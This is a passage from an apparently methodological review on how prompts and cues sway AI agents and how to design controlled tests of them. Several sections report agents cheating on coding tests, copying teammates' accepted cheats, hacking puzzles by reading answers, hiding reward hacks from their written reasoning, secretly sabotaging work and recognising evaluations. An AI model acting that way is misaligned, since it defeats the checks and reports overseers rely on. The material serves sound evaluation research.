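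More cooperation isn't always better for the agent's owner. In one version of the game, a player gets 45 points if both cooperate, 15 if both defect, 90 for defecting against a cooperator and 10 for cooperating against a defector. People who moved second in that version cooperated 15% of the time after the first player cooperated and 10% of the time after the first player defected. Against them, a first player earns an average of about 15 points by cooperating (0.15 × 45 + 0.85 × 10) and about 23 by defecting (0.10 × 90 + 0.90 × 15). GPT-4o cooperated 94% of the time when it moved first in this version, so against these people it would have earned its owner fewer points than if it had always defected.

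Mizuki Sakai and colleagues tested whether personality prompts change cooperation, in a study described in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026). They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, setting one of five personality traits at a time to its highest or lowest value. High agreeableness increased cooperation in all three models, and the other traits had little effect.

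Psychologists define agreeableness partly as a tendency to cooperate, so telling a model that it is highly agreeable is close to telling it to cooperate. The result shows that models act on such a description, but it hardly shows that personality has an effect separate from that of an instruction to cooperate.

Cooperating more also made the models easier to exploit, a concern that *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) raises too. Hedrih reports that this mainly affected the older models, while the newer ones became wary of opponents who defected. He gives no effect sizes, so an operator can't tell how much more the models would cooperate or how much easier they would be to exploit.

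### Retraining for the same end

Instead of asking a model to be fair or cooperative, a developer can train it to be. Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. They wrote down what an agent should value, worked out the best choices in simple games, and trained the model on those choices and the reasoning behind them. One version cared only about its own payoff. The other, a "moral" version, also asked what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Leaving aside terms for envy and guilt, the formula behind it is

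u = (1 − κ) × (expected payoff given what others will probably do) + κ × (expected payoff if others did the same).

The number κ is the weight given to the moral question. Suppose each player gets 75 points if both cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 80 and leaves the other with 20. Each player has an even chance of moving first. A player who is sure the other will open by cooperating can gain 5 points by defecting in reply, but only when moving second, so the average gain is 2.5. If everyone replied that way, each player would average (80 + 20) ÷ 2 = 50 points instead of 75, a loss of 25. Cooperation is better when 25κ exceeds 2.5(1 − κ), so for any κ above about 0.09. A small weight is enough here, but the better choice depends on the payoffs, which GPT-4o without retraining had mostly ignored.

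Lu and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile because wording that works in one game may fail in another, where different considerations matter. To test whether retraining does better, they had the models set prices for two competing sellers, a task outside the training games. They hinted at keeping prices high in some prompts and stressed competition in others. The original GPT-4o changed its prices most between the two kinds of prompt. The retrained self-interested version changed its prices less, and the retrained moral version changed them least.

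This is useful evidence that retraining can make behaviour depend less on wording, though it comes from a single base model. Lu and colleagues also found that retraining improved results on safety tests for bias and resistance to misuse, and left accuracy on short factual questions about the same. But under the competitive prompts, the moral version set prices well below what would have been best for its seller. The seller might object to this even though customers would welcome it, so someone still has to decide whose interests the agent should serve.

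Retraining also requires access that many operators don't have. So does steering, which means adjusting a model's internal signals as it runs. *CogBias* (2026) found that steering could partly reduce cognitive biases, but the signals to adjust are specific to each model, so developers would have to retest the method on each new model family. Prompts are much easier to change, which helps explain why people keep trying them despite the mixed results.

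### How many studies measure benefit

Eight of the studies found compared prompts on AI systems and checked whether the results were better by a stated standard. Four were about bias or reasoning, three were about politeness, encouragement or tips, and one was about honesty. The basket game, with its optimal reveals, and the defensive prompts tested by Cuvin and colleagues bring the total to ten. This count excludes the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, because it measured people's decisions, and the work on personality prompts, because cooperation isn't a benefit in itself.

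The search started from a list of known studies and the references in the Behavioural Insights Team's report, then covered particular titles on preprint servers, PubMed Central and the web. It did not include a search by topic for honesty reminders, moral prompts or social norms, so ten is a minimum.

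## Designing a test that isolates the effect

In many experiments so far, something other than the intervention could explain part of the result, such as the mere presence of extra text or one lucky choice of words. A researcher can rule out most of these explanations, but has to make most of the design choices this requires before the first run.

Suppose an operator's agent buys coffee for offices. Users ask for the best value, but the agent often picks a familiar brand that costs more per gram. The operator is thinking of adding a line to the agent's standing instructions: "Most careful shoppers compare unit prices before buying." This example is invented.

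### Fix the outcome, the scenarios and the smallest useful effect

The outcome could be the share of runs in which the agent buys the cheapest coffee per gram that meets the user's request. The operator also has to decide how to score a run that ends with an empty cart. If the operator excludes those runs, a line that makes the agent give up on difficult orders could look like an improvement.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start. It covers tests of what models can do, not tests of how they tend to behave, but this advice applies to both.

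The politeness experiment by Meincke and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on what counts as passing a question. If most of the 100 answers to a question have to be right, GPT-4o beat random guessing by 22 percentage points. If all 100 have to be right, it beat guessing by 5 points, which could be chance. Each standard suits some purpose, so a researcher who has already seen the results could justify whichever one supports the conclusion they prefer.

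*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites evidence that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt, such as how it specifies the format of an answer, can change a model's output dramatically. Someone who tests an intervention with enough formats will probably find one in which it works.

The scenarios should come from the agent's real work, for example a random sample of last month's orders. Scenarios picked because they produce striking behaviour don't measure how the agent behaves in that work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for simulated workplaces in which agents would sabotage their work or help with fraud, and revised the scenarios while testing them on particular models. They warn that a low rate of misbehaviour in another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version of the scenario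 that would trigger it.

The operator also has to decide how large a gain would be worth having. An extra line costs almost nothing, so 5 percentage points might be enough. A higher reasoning setting that multiplies the cost of each order would need to produce a larger gain. Without such a threshold, the operator may count a half-point gain in a large experiment as a success, or run an experiment too small to detect a useful gain and conclude that the line is worthless.

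### Choose the controls

Comparing runs with and without the new line shows whether adding it changes anything. To find out why, the operator needs two more versions of the prompt. One contains a placebo cue, text of similar length and form that should have no effect. The other asks for the behaviour directly.

| Version | Added line | Best-value purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | None | 60% |
| Placebo cue | "Most careful shoppers store coffee in a dry cupboard." | 66% |
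| Social cue | "Most careful shoppers compare unit prices before buying." | 74% |
| Plain instruction | "Compare unit prices before buying." | 90% |

The social cue raises purchases of the best-value coffee by 14 points, but the placebo raises them by 6, so only the remaining 8 points can come from the cue's mention of unit prices. The plain instruction doesn't mention other shoppers and raises purchases much more, so the operator has no reason to use the social cue. In the die-roll experiments, a direct ban on misreporting likewise stopped more cheating than reminders about honesty did.

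A placebo controls only for what it shares with the cue. The one in the table, like the cue, mentions careful shoppers. If the word "careful" makes the agent more thorough, both lines will have that effect and comparing them will not reveal it. With a placebo about the weather, the cue's measured effect would include the effect of that word. The weather placebo is better for measuring the effect of the whole sentence, while the one in the table is better for measuring only the effect of the part about unit prices.

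Any placebo might have an effect of its own. The neutral sentence in the headphones experiment swayed GPT-4o, so it is safer to use several. For a pre-ticked box, a placebo could be a mark of the same size that carries no recommendation, such as an item number.

### Vary the wording

Testing one sentence supports a claim about that sentence only. To support a claim about social cues, the operator needs to test several sentences that express the same idea. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which sentences the operator favours writes them before anyone has seen results.

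Suppose ten wordings raise best-value purchases by 8 points on average. If each adds between 5 and 11 points, the idea itself seems to work. If one adds 62 points and the other nine add 2 each, the average is still 8, but the operator has found one unusual sentence. The results for each wording therefore need to appear alongside the average.

An operator who plans to use only the best wording should test it again on new scenarios, as with the encouraging messages for maths problems.

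The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the cue. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, a personal research page, reports that the same phrases encouraging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when placed in two different prompts. An operator who uses several sets of standing instructions should test the cue in each.

### Randomise positions and balance the options

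Some agents buy whatever they see first. If the best-value coffee is always first on the page, such an agent will choose it under every version of the prompt, so the cue can't improve its choices. If that coffee is first only in the runs with the cue, the cue will appear to work. The operator should put it first in a randomly chosen half of the runs for each version.

When the cue marks one option, such as a tick beside a product, the researcher should also vary which product gets it, as Halimeh and colleagues did in their supermarket. In the coffee test, two page orders and four versions of the prompt make eight combinations per scenario, so testing each combination 12 times would take 96 runs.

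The order of the runs also matters. If all the control runs take place on Monday and all the cue runs on Thursday, a change to the model on Wednesday will look like an effect of the cue. Mixing the control and cue runs at random throughout the test avoids this. An error often shows up as a difference between groups of control runs that should match, such as those from the first and last days.

### Count scenarios as well as runs

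Running 20 scenarios 100 times each provides far less evidence than running 2,000 different scenarios once each, because runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. For example, an agent that has just picked the best-value coffee from a page will probably do so again on the same page.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between runs of the same scenario. At ρ = 0, two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of two different scenarios. At ρ = 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way. If each scenario has m runs, the loss of information is given by the design effect:

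design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 2,000 runs are as informative as 2,000 ÷ 30.7, or about 65, independent runs. A measured rate of 50% then has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent would give a margin of about 2 points.

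Running the same scenarios more often barely helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated answers to one item are never worth more than 1/ρ independent answers. At ρ = 0.3, that limit is 3.3 per scenario, or about 67 for all 20 scenarios. Ten runs of each scenario would already be worth 54 independent answers. Using the 2,000 runs on 200 scenarios, with ten runs each, would raise that to about 540.

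Measured values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention in their answers, and *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, found fairly low values but had many answers per prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, used a temperature of 0, at which a model's answers hardly vary. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. The figure for Zhou and colleagues in the last column comes from applying the formula to their median correlation.

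| Study | Answers | Different items | ρ | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Named* | 2,400 | 120 | 0.26 | 407 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | 8,830 | 350 | 0.17 | about 1,716 |
| *GYROval* | 6,750 | 225 | close to 1 | about 225 |
| Zhou and colleagues (one model, one prompt) | 495 | 99 | 0.74 | about 124 |

*The Granularity Gap* reports intervals that treat all the answers as independent, and states that this makes them about 2.3 times too narrow. Its main findings still hold in an analysis by prompt, so this mistake doesn't always reverse a conclusion. The mistake is more dangerous when an effect is barely significant.

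Zhou and colleagues also calculated that even unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the interval for the median model by only 14%, and by at most 23% for any model. On average, a model either solved a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five for about 80% of problems. They recommend running each problem two or three times to estimate the correlation, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Shopping choices may vary more from run to run than programming results do, in which case repetition would be more useful.

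This assumes that the claim is about scenarios beyond those in the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the agent will only place the same 20 orders, extra runs of those orders are what the operator needs. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set.

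### Compare within scenarios

The simple design effect suits a single rate or a comparison between two different sets of scenarios. The coffee test instead runs every version of the prompt in every scenario, which is more efficient because a scenario that is hard with the cue is usually also hard without it. *Who Gets Named* compared models on the same prompts, and explains that widening its intervals by the simple design effect would have corrected them in the wrong direction.

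A simple and sound method is to calculate the cue's effect in each scenario and treat those effects as the data. Suppose the social cue beats the placebo by an average of 8 points over 20 scenarios, and the effects have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is 15 ÷ √20, or about 3.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 15 points. The cue probably helps, but the operator can't tell whether the gain exceeds the 5-point threshold. The test would need about 70 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points.

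Scenarios can also resemble each other. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between models on exam questions from 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but with groups that large, it nearly doubled the number of questions needed. For one pair of models, the design effect (the factor by which that number grows) was 31.5, because the gap between them came mostly from a few subjects. If half of the coffee scenarios come from one shop, they may likewise share a quirk of its pages.

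Rewording a scenario doesn't create a new one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a test prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit, which reduced one set of 195 prompts to 75 units. Using ten wordings of the cue helps show whether the result depends on wording, but there are still only 20 shopping problems.

### Claims about models in general

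If the operator uses one model, the test needs only that model. A researcher who wants to claim that social cues work on language models in general has to sample models as well as runs, and six models is a small sample however many times each is run.

Suppose the cue adds 2, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 31 points on six models, and that each figure is exact. The average is 13 points, but the 95% interval for the average model runs from about 2 to 24. More runs wouldn't narrow it, because all the uncertainty comes from differences between models. An interval calculated only from the runs would be tiny, but it would describe only those six models.

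Even the wider interval assumes that the six models are a random sample, which they rarely are. The six in the supermarket experiment by Halimeh and colleagues came from only three companies. Models also make similar mistakes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify the same software packages and estimated that their combined answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. That estimate is for classification, and models' responses to cues may be either more or less similar.

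The UK's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a statistical framework for data in which runs are grouped by task and several models attempt the same tasks. It estimates the variation at each level together. This kind of analysis avoids treating repeated runs as independent evidence, but it can't make up for testing too few models. A researcher with six models can avoid that problem by naming them and limiting the claim to them.

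### Choose an effect measure

For most operators, the best measure is the change in the outcome itself, measured in units such as percentage points or dollars. Odds ratios can make a modest change look large, as they did in the supermarket experiment.

Standardised effects such as Cohen's d are worse for comparing models with people. Cohen's d divides by a standard deviation, which is mostly the spread between individuals in a study of people, but the spread between runs in a study of one model. The spread between runs can be very small.

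Suppose a basket of groceries gets a health score out of 100, and some cue lowers the average from 70 to 68. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10, the effect on people is d = 0.2, which is small. If the agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the same two-point drop gives d = 2. Lowering the temperature until the standard deviation is 0.2 would raise d to 10, although the drop would still be two points. If every run gives the same answer, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes earlier experiments that had this problem, and finds that temperature is one of the main reasons for the lack of variation.

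In an experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, agents read violent passages before shopping for groceries and then chose less healthy food. Across 2,250 runs, the effects ranged from 1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations. These are far larger than the average published effect of a nudge on people, but they don't show that the agents were more easily swayed, because the two sets of results are divided by different kinds of spread. A user would need to know how the contents of the basket changed to judge the harm. Researchers would also need runs with a neutral passage of the same length before they could attribute the change to violence.

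*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that repeating human experiments on models often gives larger effects than in people, and significant results where the original study found none. Low variation between runs would produce both, so it may help explain this pattern, though some of the differences may be real.

### Results at 0% or 100%

If the agent already buys the best-value coffee in 98% of control runs, no cue can raise that rate by more than 2 percentage points, so a null result is weak evidence about the cue's effect. Scenarios in which the agent never succeeds may be just as uninformative.

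Scenarios that always end the same way, whatever the prompt, can hide a large effect in an average. If 80% of scenarios are like this, an average gain of 5 points means a gain of 25 points in the rest. The operator can find these scenarios in a pilot and make some of them harder or easier, for instance by changing the price gap. The main test should use new runs, because a scenario that came out near 50% in a small pilot may have done so by chance.

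A rate of 0% in a small number of runs is also weak evidence that an intervention prevents a rare behaviour. In one scenario by Lynch and colleagues, a simulated AI laboratory asks an agent to help with an experiment to which the agent has objected. Ten of the twelve models never secretly sabotaged the work in 20 runs each, but the 95% interval for each of those models' sabotage rates still reaches about 16%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

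Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts are enough to make a clean result less than 5% likely. For a rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires about 3,000. Showing that an intervention has halved a rare problem is harder. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 77% as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. Kaur's figures also assume roughly independent trials, so running 30 prompts 100 times each would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent prompts.

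### Check actions as well as words

A cue about careful shopping may lead an agent to write more about unit prices but still buy the same coffee. The test should therefore score what is in the cart and what the shop charged. If another model has to judge the outcome, the operator should hide from it which version of the prompt each run used. NAAIMES also advises checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

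Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of a model's words diverging from its actions. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

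Measuring only the reasoning would have suggested a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence is only two small runs. The intervention was training rather than a prompt, but a prompt that discourages talk of shortcuts could also reduce the talk without reducing the shortcuts, and a test that scores only the text wouldn't detect this.

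### Look for test recognition

Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose an agent pads expense claims in 30% of real tasks, and a reminder would lower that to 10%. If the agent recognises the test and pads claims in only 5% of tasks with or without the reminder, the test will not show the reminder's benefit.

A reminder that does nothing in real use may still appear to work in a test. If its odd wording makes the test easier to recognise, the agent may pad fewer claims in the runs with the reminder. A model trained to please may be especially prone to this. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that training a model to be more sycophantic, meaning more eager to agree with or flatter people, increased its awareness of being evaluated. This is evidence that sycophancy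 and evaluation awareness are linked, but it doesn't show that recognising the test explains the result of any particular nudge experiment.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how strongly a model's behaviour can depend on whether it is told that it is being tested. The paper uses a model built for research that produces a certain marker more often when the prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. Ordinary models may react less, since this one was built to show the behaviour.

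The easiest check is to read the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to show whether suspicion affected the sabotage. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that an agent didn't suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can distinguish tests from real use internally without mentioning it, and that the internal signal doesn't necessarily predict how much its behaviour will change.

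Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a record comes from a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute does this, with records of its own staff using a coding agent as the real examples. It separates clues in the task from clues in the environment, such as unrealistic replies from software tools. For a nudge experiment, the most useful comparison is between versions of the prompt. If a model identifies runs with the cue as tests more often than runs with the placebo, recognition could explain the cue's effect. But this check only measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the model may not be looking for one while it shops.

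Another option is to repeat the experiment twice, once telling the model that it is a test and once telling it that it isn't. If the effect appears both times, it is less likely to be due to the model recognising the test, though the model may not believe either statement.

Researchers with access to a model's internal signals can try to weaken its recognition of being tested and see whether the effect disappears. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains that this can mislead because the signals for recognising a test may overlap with those for refusing a request. The adjustment can therefore change the model's behaviour directly, even if recognition had nothing to do with that behaviour.

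## Checking whether a result carries over to other models and real use

A well-controlled experiment shows how a cue affected specific models on specific tasks at the time of testing. Operators usually want to use the cue with another model, a later version or a busier page, and any of these changes can alter the effect.

### Other models

An average over several models may not match the result for any of them. In the tipping experiment, the smallest Llama 2 model gained 11 points from a $10 offer and the largest lost 4. The average of the two is a gain of about 3 points, which neither model showed.

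An average can also mix models that respond to an intervention with models that don't. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) gave teams of agents coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. A scripted teammate said it had cheated, said it had honestly reported the problem, or stayed silent. Across seven models, agents cheated 62.9% of the time with a silent teammate and 55.7% with an honest one.

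The honest teammate mattered only for models that "had not yet decided", so the average drop of 7.2 points across all seven models understates its effect on them. In the team's earlier work with the same tasks, two of the seven models never cheated and one always did. If the teammate had no effect on those three here, it lowered cheating in the other four by an average of about 13 points (7.2 × 7 ÷ 4).

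Similar coding tasks produced larger differences between models in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which sometimes included a cheat marked as accepted. When the record contained one such cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see one. This may not hold for other Claude models or tasks. Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

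Models also differ in how they respond to direct instructions. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles and counted how often they tried to look up the answer or read it from the test software. A standard instruction told the models to solve each puzzle legitimately. A severe one listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The table shows how many of the 23 puzzles a model tried to cheat on.

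| Model | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.6 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | no valid run | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On average, the severe instruction raised the share of puzzles that models solved without cheating from 26% to 34%. It eliminated cheating by Claude Opus 4.8 but barely affected Grok 4.20. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to test such prompts on each model.

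The figures for Qwen3 Coder Next are less informative than they look. Each model tried each puzzle once per instruction, and chance alone can change the number of puzzles a model cheats on by about four. A model that cheats on only four therefore has little room to show an improvement.

### Why percentage points don't transfer

Models differ widely in how often they cheat, even before any intervention. The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models, but doesn't test any intervention. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last two as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

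If a reminder lowered Grok 4.7's cheating rate by 20 percentage points, it couldn't lower GPT-6.2 Astra's by that much, because Astra's rate is already below 1%.

Stating the effect as a proportion helps a little, but the proportion also varies between models. In the hacking puzzles, the severe instruction cut cheating by 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 and by about a sixth for Grok 4.20. Even if a reminder halved cheating on every model, it would remove about 31 percentage points from Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate and 0.4 from GPT-6.2 Astra's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, an operator would need about 36 independent runs with the reminder and 36 without it for Gemini, and about 5,800 of each for GPT.

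The starting rate of cheating depends on the test as well as the model. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts when models had no instruction against it, compared with 3.4% in an earlier audit of the same benchmark. They attribute the gap partly to their broader definition of cheating and partly to instructions in other tests that may already have suppressed it. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will cheat as often in the operator's own work as it does in a public tracker, and needs to do control runs with the new model.

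### Models that played no part in the design

Trying 20 wordings on one model and keeping the best fits the wording to that model. A fairer test is to choose the wording using one or two models, then try it unchanged on others, preferably from different companies. Cherep and colleagues did something close to this in the basket game, where reveals designed for people helped most models but not all.

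Even if a cue helps all five models that had no part in its design, the result supports only a modest claim about other models. A cue that helps only 55% of models would still help all five randomly chosen models about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so five successes are compatible with a 45% failure rate. For an operator, a test on the model that the agent will use is more informative than a high success rate on others.

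### New versions

Successive versions of a model can respond as differently as models from different companies. In the hacking puzzles, the standard instruction had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 4.6 but nearly stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from hacking. An operator who dropped the instruction after testing it on the older version would have missed a large benefit on the newer one.

Starting rates also change between model versions. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs on the tracker and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The second figure has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A reminder that was useful for the older version might have little cheating left to prevent in the newer one.

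Most experiments on interventions used models that are no longer the most advanced. The dates below are publication dates, and some of the models were already old by then.

| Experiment | Published | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty messages for die rolls | 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 |
| Politeness | 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| Basket game, preprint | May 2025 | Eight models, including GPT-4o, o3-Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
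| Online shop with edited pages | 2025 | 17 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick |
| Basket game, journal article | 2026 | Six more, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Simulated supermarket | 2026 | Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Instructions against cheating | July 2026 | 22 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
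| Honest and cheating teammates | November 2026 | Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Records of accepted cheats | November 2026 | Several models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 |

By early December 2026, the models on Gray Swan's tracker included GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and several versions of Gemini 4. Of these, only Claude Opus 5.5 appears in the table, and only in two experiments about cheating on code. The experiments on defaults, labels and suggestions all used models at least one generation older.

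Results from older models may still apply to some agents, because operators don't always switch to the newest model. An operator should check exactly which model version an agent uses before deciding which studies are relevant.

An operator needs to repeat the test after changing the model or version, even if the provider describes the update as minor. The same applies to changes in reasoning effort, because GPT-5's response to defaults depended heavily on that setting. New standing instructions can also interact with a cue, and sending the agent screenshots instead of page code can change whether it receives the cue. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the operator also needs to repeat the test on a schedule.

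The repeat can be much smaller than the original. With 100 scenarios, each run once with the cue and once without it, the standard error of the difference is roughly 7 percentage points. A repeat of this size is enough to detect that a 20-point gain has vanished, but not that it has shrunk to 10 points. Each repeat should use the same scenarios, so that a change in the tasks can't explain a change in the result.

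### Longer tasks

Most of the experiments on cues gave agents short tasks. In the shop with edited pages, a run ended after at most ten actions. An agent that plans a trip or writes software may take hundreds, and a line it read at the start makes up a smaller share of its context as the task goes on.

The hacking puzzles provide some evidence on whether an instruction wears off. Each run could last 30 minutes, and agents made an average of 56 tool calls per puzzle. If the severe instruction faded, one might expect the remaining cheating to start later in the run. The median starting point moved from 42% to 52% of the way through, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few agents cheated under the severe instruction, so the comparison could easily have missed a real delay.

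A cue's effect can also grow over time. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. A test that stopped after one round would have measured about a third of the eventual effect.

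Whether the effect lasts into a new task depends on what the agent carries over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the comparison group's 32%. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove much of an influence, whether wanted or unwanted. In the large networks, where no submission had the accepted label, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

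None of these experiments varied only the length of a task, so an operator can't learn from them how many steps a useful reminder will remain effective for. The operator can find out by placing the same decision early in some runs and late in others.

### Stated goals and several cues at once

In the shop with edited pages, a sentence about the user's preferences could nearly erase a cue's effect. But the coding experiments show that models don't always follow a stated rule. Vaid's agents were all instructed not to cheat on the tests, but most models cheated once the record included a cheat that had been accepted.

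The difference may arise because a shopping preference was enough to determine the choice, whereas the coding agents faced two demands they couldn't both meet. Honest code would break no rule but would fail a test. An operator should therefore test scenarios in which the user's goals conflict, such as a request for a cheap flight that arrives before noon when no cheap flight does.

Real pages also show several cues together. A shop may preselect a product, call it a best seller and warn that few are left. The experiments in the supermarket and the shop with edited pages tested cues one at a time, so they don't show the combined effect. We can't safely estimate it by adding the separate effects, because if two cues each raise a product's share from 50% to 90%, adding their effects would give an impossible share of 130%.

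The effect of a protective cue also depends on the other cues present. When the record didn't label a teammate's cheat, a chat warning from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule sharply reduced cheating, to 20% of agents. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after the same warning. Someone who had tested only the first situation would have greatly overestimated the protection. In a further experiment, a second warning helped. There, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two.

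Harmful cues can compound too. In the finance questions, several misleading sentences together lowered GPT-4o's accuracy far more than any one of them did.

A factorial design, which switches each cue on or off independently, measures combinations efficiently. Three cues produce eight versions of a page, and every run helps estimate the effect of each cue. Ten cues produce 1,024 versions, so an operator would have to test only the combinations that real pages are most likely to contain.

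### What six million Etsy listings show

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) provides evidence from a real market, using product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. It defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. For example, a seller might add a phrase that human buyers ignore but that sways a shopping agent. Nobody has to intend the effect.

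They measured how much a listing's text helps a model predict whether an AI system would recommend the product. The measure, usable information, is the drop in a given class of models' uncertainty about an outcome once they see the text. If V is the class of models, X the text and Y the outcome, then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of the best model in the class when it is given no text, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty of the best model that is given the text. Both are measured in bits, as the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome.

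Suppose an AI system recommends half of the products and rejects the other half. Without the text, a model predicting each decision can do no better than give both outcomes a probability of 50%, which leaves an uncertainty of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If the text lets the model give the actual decision a probability of 80% every time, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits. The text then holds 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits of usable information.

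Whether encrypting a listing removes information depends on who is reading it. In the ordinary mathematical sense, none of the information is lost, but a model that can't decrypt the text can no longer use it.

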